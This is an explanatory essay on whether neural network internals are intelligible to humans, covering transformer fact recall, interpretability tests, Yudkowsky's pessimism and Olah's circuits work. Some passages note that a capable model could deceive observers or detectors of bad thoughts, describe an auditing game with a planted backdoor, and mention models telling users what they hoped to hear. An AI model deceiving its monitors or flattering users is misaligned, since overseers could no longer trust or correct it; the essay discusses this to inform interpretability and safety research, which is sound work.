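# Whether Neural Network Internals Turned Out Intelligible to Humans

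## What it would mean to understand a network from the inside

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. An automatic procedure called training changes the weights in small steps until the network does some task well, such as naming the objects in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. Engineers do not choose the weights themselves. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to use the numbers inside a trained network to explain how it does its task.

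For many years people expected little from attempts to understand a network from the inside. Some thought its internals would be opaque, unreadable by any method available to humans, while others thought they would be alien, with concepts and procedures that didn't match human ones. Researchers have since reported internal parts that they can read and large parts that they cannot, and they disagree about how much each finding counts. Weighing these findings requires a rough picture of what a network contains and a view of what would count as understanding it. Much of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

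### One prompt through a transformer

A language model should continue the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". An interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available transformer with 2.8 billion weights, processes prompts of this form for 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. The team put a completed example about golf before each prompt because the model then answered more reliably.

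The model begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers. The list for "Jordan" starts out the same whether the text concerns the athlete, the river or the country. From this point on every position in the text has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer of the transformer adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as a plain sum:

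xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here x is the residual stream at one position, a is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and m is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. It uses these proportions to take a weighted average of what those positions hold, transforms it with the head's own parameters, and adds the result to the current position.

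The MLP works on one position at a time:

m = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

The matrix W_in computes thousands of weighted sums of the residual stream. The function σ pushes negative sums close to zero and lets large positive ones through. Each result is the activation of one neuron. The matrix W_out holds a fixed list of numbers for each neuron, and the MLP adds that list to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

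After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this final step the same way. Because the scores come from a simple multiplication, researchers can also apply the step to the residual stream at a middle layer to see which tokens already score highest.

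In the Michael Jordan case, the Google DeepMind team found that different layers handle different steps. Neither name alone identifies the sport, since there are many Michaels and many Jordans. In the first two layers, attention brings the information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Over MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero), the stream at that position comes to hold the sport in a form that a weighted sum can read out. By layer 6, this readout was right for about 90% of the athletes. A fixed weighting of activations like this one is called a direction, and a concept can be more or less present along it. Later attention heads, notably one in layer 16, carry the sport to the final position, where it raises the score of "basketball".

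Geva and colleagues had found a similar order of events in two other models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 factual prompts each. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the original answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, at somewhat earlier layers, lowered it by 35 to 45%. But Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms for recalling a fact, whose contributions add up to favor the right answer.

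### Why the weights come without an explanation

Training starts from random weights. Over a great deal of text, it repeatedly measures the loss, which is how far off the network's predictions are, and nudges every weight in whichever direction lowers it. The programmers decide how many layers there are, how long the lists are, what text to use and how to measure the loss. Nobody writes an instruction to join first names to surnames in the first two layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

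Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can see every weight in a neural network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number in the middle of a run. Scientists rarely have this much access to what they study. To identify what researchers still don't know, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical or numerical implementation. People know a neural network's implementation completely, but they have to discover its algorithm, much as a biologist would.

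### Three senses of "intelligible"

Someone who says they understand part of a network may mean that they know what it represents, that they know how it computes, or that their explanation leaves out nothing important. The Michael Jordan example shows how much these can differ.

*What the network represents.* The usual unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this person plays basketball". Its exact definition is disputed, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that nobody has a satisfying formal one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from earlier work by Harding. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it damages performance. And a researcher must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. For example, transplanting the right activations from a baseball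 player's name should push the model towards answering "baseball" for Michael Jordan. The first criterion is the easiest to show and proves the least. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

*How the network computes.* Reading the sport from the stream after layer 6 does not explain how five layers of neurons turned a name into a sport. The Google DeepMind team tried to find out and mostly failed. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. An answer would be a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons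 by representing them as overlapping directions. The most popular tool against it, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues note that this breaks up the inputs and outputs of the network's mechanisms but does not describe the mechanisms themselves.

An explanation of a network can leave out something important. The circuit for athletes covers three sports, and only athletes for whom the model already gave the right sport more than half of the probability. Everything else that Pythia 2.8B does falls outside it. The activations or behaviour that an explanation fails to cover are its unexplained remainder, and for some purposes the remainder matters most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) raises the safety concern that a circuit accounting for average behaviour may miss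 a pathway that becomes active only on unusual or hostile prompts.

A printout of all a network's weights would be a complete description of it, but would explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore tie explanation to compression. A good explanation is much shorter than the thing it explains, but it also has to be short in a way that helps a person follow it, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to read.

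### Opaque is one thing, alien another

Whether people can read a part of a network is a separate question from whether its contents resemble human thinking, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

Some parts of a network are readable and resemble human associations. Geva and colleagues took GPT-2's residual stream at the last token of "Iron Man", in layer 40 of 48, and passed it through the final prediction step as though the model had already finished. Among the highest-scoring tokens were "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics", "armor" and "Stark", roughly what a person would say when free-associating. Across many subjects, close to half of the top fifty tokens at such positions also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This is a crude measure of relatedness, and it doesn't explain the other half.

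Other parts are readable but use methods unlike a person's. In clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, a person adds and then takes away 12. A small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 learned to do a version of this task differently, using a Fourier transform to turn the numbers into waves and then working with those. People can follow the method, which is ordinary mathematics, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that researchers recognised it only after taking the network apart. They also mention a milder case, image classifiers that recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape.

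The athlete lookup is a fair example of something both opaque and human. People also know that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and they too learn such facts one at a time by rote, but nobody can read how the neurons implement the lookup. Sharkey and colleagues likewise argue that even if language models wrote exactly as people do, that would not make the models easy to understand, because nobody has a mechanistic account of how people write.

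We can only suspect that a network is both opaque and alien, because confirming that it is alien requires understanding how it works. Networks that predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence are good candidates, since they do something no human can do unaided. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concept" more narrowly, for a concept that matters to the network's computation and that no effort or translation could make comprehensible to humans. In that sense, the wave method for clock arithmetic is not alien, because humans can understand it. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether networks are alien comes from people using the word in these two different senses.

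### What an explanation has to survive

People easily see meaning where there is none, so the field needs tests that a merely plausible explanation would fail. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators looked at the texts that most strongly activated a direction in BERT, an older language model. The annotators saw markedly different meanings in the same direction depending on which collection the texts came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions also tend to yield plausible descriptions.

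One way to test an explanation is to use it to predict something new. If a neuron supposedly detects basketball players, a researcher (or another AI system) can use that description to predict its activation on new text and compare the prediction with the real number. A harder test is to predict where the network will go wrong. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

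A tougher test is to intervene on the network. In ablation, researchers switch off a part of the network and see what changes. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For instance, they might copy activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This reveals only the parts that handle the difference between the prompts. It misses whatever establishes that the answer should be a city, because both prompts share that. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations and check whether the expected behaviour appears. Zhao's rule of thumb is that ablation tests whether a part is necessary and steering tests whether it is sufficient in that context. Zhao warns, however, that steering may bypass the steps the network would normally take to produce the behaviour.

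The size of an intervention's effect can mislead. After researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network often partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the head was doing nothing. A large effect does not establish what a part does either. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird stops singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that an intervention can show that a part is causally relevant, but that identifying its causal role takes further experiments designed to distinguish between rival explanations.

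Zhao describes a test for completeness that replaces everything outside the proposed explanation with baseline values and checks whether the behaviour survives. The Google DeepMind team did something close to this. Replacing the later readout with a simple three-way classifier derived from the model's own weights lowered accuracy on the chosen athletes from 100% to 98%. When they also replaced the outputs of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with averages, accuracy was 94% if they kept enough MLP layers and 85% if they stopped at layer 6. Passing such a test is limited evidence, because several different circuits can produce the same behaviour and a steady score on one task can hide damage to another.

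Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same answers, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. A memorised table and the wave method give identical answers in clock arithmetic, so researchers can tell which one a network is using only by examining its intermediate activations.

Researchers have not settled how many of these tests an explanation must pass, or in what combination. Hu and colleagues argue that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from experimental findings to claims about mechanisms. They propose five principles, drawn largely from the history of neuroscience, which are not yet a standard. Sharkey and colleagues, a group that includes many of the field's leading practitioners, independently support the complaint. They write that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses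 as conclusions, and that different methods applied to the same phenomenon have produced different interpretations. Even if researchers agreed on rules, they would still have to choose how much precision to require, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue depends on what the explanation is for. An account that names the right sport for 85% of athletes is a good start for someone curious about how a model stores facts, but of little use to someone who has to guarantee what the model will do.

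## The expectation that learned minds would be alien and opaque

One reason to expect neural networks to be hard to interpret is much older than language models. In the 1980s, a group of psychologists and computer scientists built small neural networks as models of the mind. Paul Smolensky, one of the group's theorists, argued in 1986 that the concepts in such a model need not match its individual units. A concept can be a pattern of activity across many units, and one unit can take part in many patterns.

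Two units are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the pattern (1, 1) stands for "dog" and the pattern (1, −1) for "asleep". A scene with "dog" at strength 2 and "asleep" at strength 1 produces the activations 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). Neither activation alone represents "dog" or "asleep". But anyone who knows the patterns can recover the strengths of both concepts, because half the sum of the activations is 2, the strength of "dog", and half their difference is 1, the strength of "asleep".

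Smolensky also worked out when we can describe a network by its patterns alone. If every unit only adds up its inputs, the laws for patterns have the same form as the laws for units. Useful networks also apply a nonlinear function to those sums, such as σ in a transformer's MLP, so the two descriptions no longer match exactly.

None of this makes a network alien, because "dog" and "asleep" are ordinary human concepts, even if they are stored inconveniently. The more pessimistic expectation is that even someone who had found all the patterns would not recognise what they stood for.

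### Item 33 and the items around it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, stated this expectation forcefully in June 2022. His *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. In item 33, he writes that an AI doesn't have thoughts "built up from the same concepts you use" and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. He wrote that nobody knew what it was thinking, partly because its matrices were opaque. He also thought it very likely that the contents would not "translate well into comprehensible human thinking" even if people could see past the numbers.

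Yudkowsky explains why this matters to him in the neighbouring items. He complains in item 25 that we have no idea what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of a transformer's attention don't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" In item 31 he argues that watching what the system does is no substitute, because a system that understands its situation could choose its behaviour to deceive. He also doesn't expect training on human writing to produce a human kind of thinking. In item 32 he describes words as traces of an outer layer of thought, and argues that the machinery underneath never gets into a dataset, so a system can't simply copy it from text.

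He also doubts that reading a network would be enough to make it safe. People could learn that a moderately capable system was planning to kill them and still not know how to build a more capable one that wasn't (item 26). If developers trained a system until a detector of bad thoughts stopped going off, they would be selecting partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses (item 27).

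Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument more concrete by comparing modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. All the work on modern networks, they say, has achieved "not even one-thousandth of that level of understanding", a figure they admit they did not calculate. They also guess that interpretability would have to come 50 to 5,000 times further before it could deal with the big problems in AI. That range is so wide that it is better evidence of their attitude than of the state of the field.

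### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from these writings, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody designed the weights, so nobody has a specification to check them against.
2. Training rewards low loss. It does not reward legibility.
3. A mind with different data and different hardware has no reason to share our concepts.
4. Tools that look for human concepts will therefore miss what matters.

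Almost everyone in the field accepts that nobody designed the weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likes his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models, interpretability researchers immediately objected. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studied the athlete prompts, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a partner at the firm later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true.

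That nobody designed the weights explains why understanding them takes research, but it leaves open whether the research will succeed. Nobody designed the heart either, and physiologists know what it does. No designer chose the waves in the clock-arithmetic network, but Nanda and his colleagues found them anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares also draw the comparison with biology, but they use it to argue that biochemists understand organs better than AI researchers understand their models, despite having no way to read off the position of every atom. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this partly to the age and funding of biology and partly to the difficulty of the problem.

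Training also doesn't reward legibility. Developers trained early language models such as GPT-2 purely to predict text. They train newer ones on other goals as well, such as correct answers to mathematical problems and responses that another AI model rates highly, and none of these goals favours an interior that people can follow. But training doesn't necessarily work against legibility either. A later layer of a transformer can use what an earlier layer wrote only if a matrix multiplication can pick it out of the residual stream. Training therefore somewhat favours storing information where a simple operation can find it, and researchers can perform the same operation. That may be why researchers could read the athletes' sports out of Pythia 2.8B with a weighted sum. This helps much less with the calculation that put the sports there, because the loss doesn't require the steps between two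 readable states to be readable.

### Would a different mind have different concepts?

The claim that a different mind has no reason to share our concepts is the most contested of the four. The obvious objection is that language models learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* with the story of an actress who must learn to predict each drunk in a particular bar individually. She may become very good at acting drunk without getting drunk. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, since she might confuse one drunk with another, so a procedure that kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would steer away from drunkenness.

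Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humans predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains share a basic structure. A language model starts out nothing like the people whose words it predicts, so they see no reason for it to use the same method. They conclude that its humane behaviour is a mask over something that isn't very human.

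The story is a good reason not to infer a model's feelings or aims from its manner, but it also suggests that the model's concepts would not be alien. The actress stays sober, but she must have an excellent concept of drunkenness, and of how Alice's drunkenness differs from Carol's. If a language model resembles her, it should contain many human concepts, because it needs them to predict people. A researcher could hope to find those concepts, whatever drives the model.

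In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth reads Yudkowsky as making a narrower claim, that an AI's concepts will be alien "at least in the places which matter". Wentworth himself favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which very different minds settle on much the same concepts, and he gives Yudkowsky's side about a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

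Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more precise than item 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because the physical world is the same for everyone who has to predict it. He expects a poorer match for concepts about what one can do with things, and a much poorer one for concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand", which doesn't describe a feature of the environment. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and might sort problems by how well seven different categories of methods work on them. He thinks human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) also depend heavily on the thinker's internals, so the mismatch would be worst in the concepts that people most want an AI to have.

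People in the same discussion raised good objections to this. One asked whether two humans don't face the same problem, since their brains differ too. Another replied that the difference is one of degree, but that an AI has a different architecture, senses and ways of acting, and so might have a concept of computing power where a human has willpower. A third argued, as the actress story suggests, that people behave enough like pursuers of goals that an efficient predictor of people should represent human values fairly explicitly, even if it doesn't share them. Knowing the right answer helps predict which mistakes students will make, and representing what people are trying and failing to say about their values may help in the same way.

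This last objection seems right about models trained on text, and it limits the argument's scope. A concept that depends on human internals is still part of the environment for a machine whose task is to predict humans. But the objection leaves open whether the machine would use the same concept when evaluating its own plans. A model could have a good representation of what people mean by "harmful" and use it only to predict what people will write.

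Yudkowsky and Soares offer behavioural evidence for alien psychology. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they list conversations between language models that turn into strange gibberish, poor prose by GPT-5 that other models rate as delightful, and invented facts that look like what the user hoped to hear. A human would be unlikely to do these things, so something does differ, but it need not be the concepts. A system with familiar concepts can combine them badly or apply them where no person would. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that human-like behaviour is weak evidence of a human-like interior, so behaviour in general can't settle what the interior contains.

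### Would the tools miss what matters?

Yudkowsky and Soares, to their credit, describe a case that tests the last step of the argument and is awkward for them. In 2024 many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had gathered statistics on the inputs that most strongly activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and had trained another AI to summarise those inputs in English. Its researchers asked the model which number was bigger, got the wrong answer, and looked up the summaries for the positions that had responded most strongly, especially at the word "bigger". Some of them concerned the 11 September attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

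The tool searched for human concepts and found that dates and Bible verses were behind the model's mistake in comparing two decimals. These concepts are familiar, but the model used them strangely, since people don't think of scripture when comparing decimals. Yudkowsky writes that he started applauding hard, and that he had never before seen someone directly debug a language model's thought. But he also kept in mind that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program, and that roughly knowing what millions of positions relate to falls far short of knowing exactly what any one of them means.

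His reservation is fair, because one repaired answer is little evidence of how much such a tool overlooks. The method also asks another AI to describe in English whatever made a position respond, so it returns a description whether or not a good one exists. The annotators who read meanings into BERT's directions had the same problem. Tools built around human concepts can't show on their own that a network contains only human concepts. Researchers also have to look at how much of the network's behaviour depends on what the tools leave unexplained, and whether that includes anything important.

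The premises therefore give us reason to expect networks to be opaque at first, and not to assume that they share our concepts. They don't make it likely that concepts learned from human text are mostly foreign to us, which is the claim in item 33, even for GPT-3. Much more of the argument holds if it is limited to how a system plans and evaluates its own actions, though there is also the least evidence about that, for or against.

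### Too large to summarise

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott, gives a reason for pessimism based on the size of models rather than on alien concepts. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind might have to fit into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress a model's behaviour that far. If it were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been orders of magnitude smaller.

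They support this with a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, who said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. Their analogies come from complex systems, which have huge numbers of weakly interacting components. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and a driver often can't explain why she chose one parking space over the one next to it. They describe the assumption that an AI reasons by specific processes a human could grasp as "just that: an assumption".

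Their main safety concern is that a short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the rare exceptions. Much of a large model's complexity may exist to handle exceptions, and dangerous behaviour often turns up in them. They also cite a discouraging record. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. Researchers also took months to find components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

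Christopher Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that interpretability researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even as the number of successes was rising fast.

The argument from size is strong against the hope that a person could read a short account of a large model and know what it will do in every case. It's weaker as an argument against understanding in general. A dictionary may run to a thousand pages, yet one sentence can explain that it lists words in alphabetical order with their meanings. That sentence can't replace the dictionary, but it does explain how the dictionary works. An account of a model might likewise explain how it stores and retrieves facts without containing the facts, and a researcher could look up particular entries when needed. An explanation also doesn't have to fit into one person's memory,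 since no biologist holds all of biology in mind.

The figure in terabytes may also overstate how much there is to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave largely the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study patterns across many neurons rather than individual parts, but it also suggests that the weights contain a good deal of repetition. This doesn't answer their worry about exceptions, because someone could understand how a model is organised and still not know whether one part of it is dangerously wrong.

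Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone will trace a decision neuron by neuron, but they are closer to the optimists than to Yudkowsky on whether learned minds have alien contents. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity that correspond to something like honesty and then strengthen or weaken them. The AI Frontiers article describes using this method to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. It can work only if a model has some usable counterpart to the human concept.

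### Inscrutable compared with what?

Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" caught on, and many people who used it concluded that AI should be made of something else. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn disputed this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). 1a3orn begins by noting that every generally intelligent animal has a brain made of huge numbers of simple connected units, and that neural networks overtook hand-written systems for vision, speech and translation within a few years. This doesn't prove that intelligence needs such a structure, as 1a3orn concedes, but nobody has built an alternative.

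Among systems with that structure, matrices look convenient to study. Biological neurons fire at separate moments, and the timing affects what they learn, so an artificial copy would be very hard to interpret. In an analog device, even reading the strength of a connection could take a great deal of work. A transformer applies its matrices in a fixed order, and anyone with the model file can copy every number.

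1a3orn then attributes the difficulty to the subject matter. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent most of what people write about, so its contents will be hard to understand whatever it is made of. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any machine learning model that predicts text as well as transformers do will also be very hard to interpret at first. 1a3orn compares people who think the matrices themselves are inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs over Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of planetary positions, in which Kepler later found his laws.

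The reply is persuasive about the alternatives but doesn't answer most of the pessimism. 1a3orn acknowledges that the vast majority of weights in models like GPT-4 remained unexplained, and that the absence of easier options could be very bad news. The comparison with Kepler also assumes that language models follow laws as simple as the three that describe planetary motion. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this, and nobody knows whether it is true.

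Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Deep Blue's engineers understood it far better than anyone understands a language model. But Deep Blue only played chess. No one has built a program that can talk about any subject and whose builders can explain what every number in it means. The comparison shows how far interpretability falls short of ordinary engineering, but it doesn't show that choosing neural networks meant giving up an equally capable design that developers could understand.

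### What would count against the expectation

A few readable parts inside a network don't refute any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares praise interpretability, and about a decade before the book they urged a major philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way to. Even in their pessimistic guess about the field's progress, they treat the distance as finite. Item 33 belongs to a list about AI powerful enough to defeat humanity, so finding a direction for basketball in a small model has limited relevance to it.

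However, if defenders dismiss every readable concept as unimportant and every readable model as too weak, no finding could count against the expectation. Yudkowsky's sentence about GPT-3 is at least a claim about an existing model, so researchers can test it now. The broader versions of the expectation also have consequences they can check.

One test is reliability. In Wentworth's account of a world where the pessimists are right, interpretability finds at best weak correlations that don't generalise, and better methods won't make it 99% reliable. If researchers could read a concept such as deception from a capable model, and the reading stayed correct about 99% of the time on inputs quite unlike those used to find it, that would be strong evidence that an important part of the model's contents is not alien. A reading that worked only on familiar examples would fit the pessimists' prediction.

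Another check is to run the completeness test on a whole model, keeping only the parts that people can describe in human terms. If the important concepts are alien, the model should lose much of its ability, especially on tasks that require planning. If the model keeps nearly all its ability, including on rare and adversarial inputs, the important work can't be happening in the undescribed parts. That result would also count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument if the descriptions were short enough to use.

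Yudkowsky's comment about electrons allows a sharper test because it implies an order. The match with human concepts should be best for the physical world, worse for possible actions and worst for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. Researchers could measure the match for each kind using the same methods on the same model. An equally good match for "electron", "useful for cutting" and "easy to understand" would be evidence against his view, although a model trained on text might represent "easy to understand" only as something people say.

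Wentworth also expects that, if the pessimists are right, the internal concepts of AI systems will keep getting more alien as the systems become more powerful. Researchers can test this before any system is dangerous by checking whether the share of internal concepts that people can recognise and use to predict behaviour falls across successive, more capable generations of models. They would have to put proportionally more effort into interpreting the larger models, because otherwise a decline might only reflect too little work.

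## The expectation that networks would be wholly or partly understandable

Two and a half years before Yudkowsky wrote item 33, Chris Olah had argued for something close to the opposite. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied what individual neurons in image classifiers do. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote down Olah's ideas in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with him. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation, and Olah replied that it was pretty accurate.

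### A very long program that people could read

A compiler translates readable code into machine instructions. Olah thought researchers could do the reverse with a neural network, turning its weights into code that a person could follow. The code might run to millions of lines, like the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, whereas most interpretability work at the time approximated what a network did in particular cases. Networks seemed to learn meaningful features, so he hoped that people willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand them all.

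Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare exceptions counts against this hope, since someone reading millions of lines can easily miss the dangerous one. Their objection that nobody can compress terabytes into a paragraph doesn't apply to it, because Olah never promised so short an explanation.

Olah also had a theory of how readability changes as networks improve. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read because each input has one coefficient. Somewhat bigger models are hard to read. Olah thought this was because their limited capacity keeps them from representing the concepts they need, so they learn confused ones instead. He therefore expected better networks to have crisper concepts, and he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to read than its weaker predecessor AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after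 which the concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

Olah and Yudkowsky both expect alien concepts in a sufficiently powerful AI, but Olah expects them much later and may mean something milder by "alien". When asked about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, he said he could only speculate, but guessed that it contained abstractions human players lack and hoped that people could still grasp them with effort. The decline he had in mind was that each concept would take more work to understand. Hubinger suspected that even this decline would apply only to people working unaided, and that people with AI assistance might keep up.

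Two image classifiers are weak evidence for a trend. The theory also treats ability as a single quantity, although a program can be much better than people at Go and unable to recognise a cat. If the theory is right, it probably applies to each subject separately. But its prediction still conflicts with that of the pessimists, who expect concepts to become steadily more alien as systems become more powerful.

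Olah saw auditing systems before deployment as the main use for interpretability. His team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger added that audits help only while the AI isn't actively deceiving the tools. Olah and his co-authors had also warned that if developers trained a model to look right in their interface, the model might learn to fool them, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about detectors of bad thoughts.

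Olah's most unusual proposal was "microscope AI". Developers would train a network only to predict, then study its internals to find out what it had learned, and leave all actions to people. Used on Google Translate, for example, this method would give people the linguistic knowledge stored in the network instead of translations. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents. The idea makes sense only if networks can contain concepts that people don't have yet but could learn by studying them.

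### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, condensed this outlook into three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study them rigorously and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

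The 2020 paper "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its three claims about neural networks speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann was right that cells are the basic unit of living things but badly wrong that they form the way crystals do.

Most of the evidence came from InceptionV1. In one of its early layers, the team found a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The images they generated to excite one of these neurons reliably showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most and the artificial drawings that excited it. When the team rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next in the family began to respond. The team could also read a curve-detecting procedure off a neuron's incoming weights,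 and found that later neurons used its output for shapes such as circles and spirals. When they set new weights by hand according to their understanding, the result behaved much like the original.

The handmade version is the most convincing, because a vague or mistaken understanding would probably have produced a detector that didn't work. But Olah and colleagues could not rule out a rare second trigger, and they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for.

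Another family of neurons in InceptionV1 is more relevant to the question of alien concepts. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth colouring on the other. The team had not expected them and found them confusing at first. They seem to help locate the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. People had no everyday word for this concept, but they understood it once they saw it, as they did the waves in clock arithmetic.

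The case for circuits began with the same curve detectors. InceptionV1 applies each neuron to one small patch of the image after another, so the weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a 5 by 5 grid. Where the two detectors have similar orientations, the strong positive weights lie along a curve in the grid. Where their orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The grid therefore shows that the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. Several layers later, the network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. The team had expected a mess and was surprised that training had produced such an orderly solution.

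These claims are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The team also named a serious obstacle, which is that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

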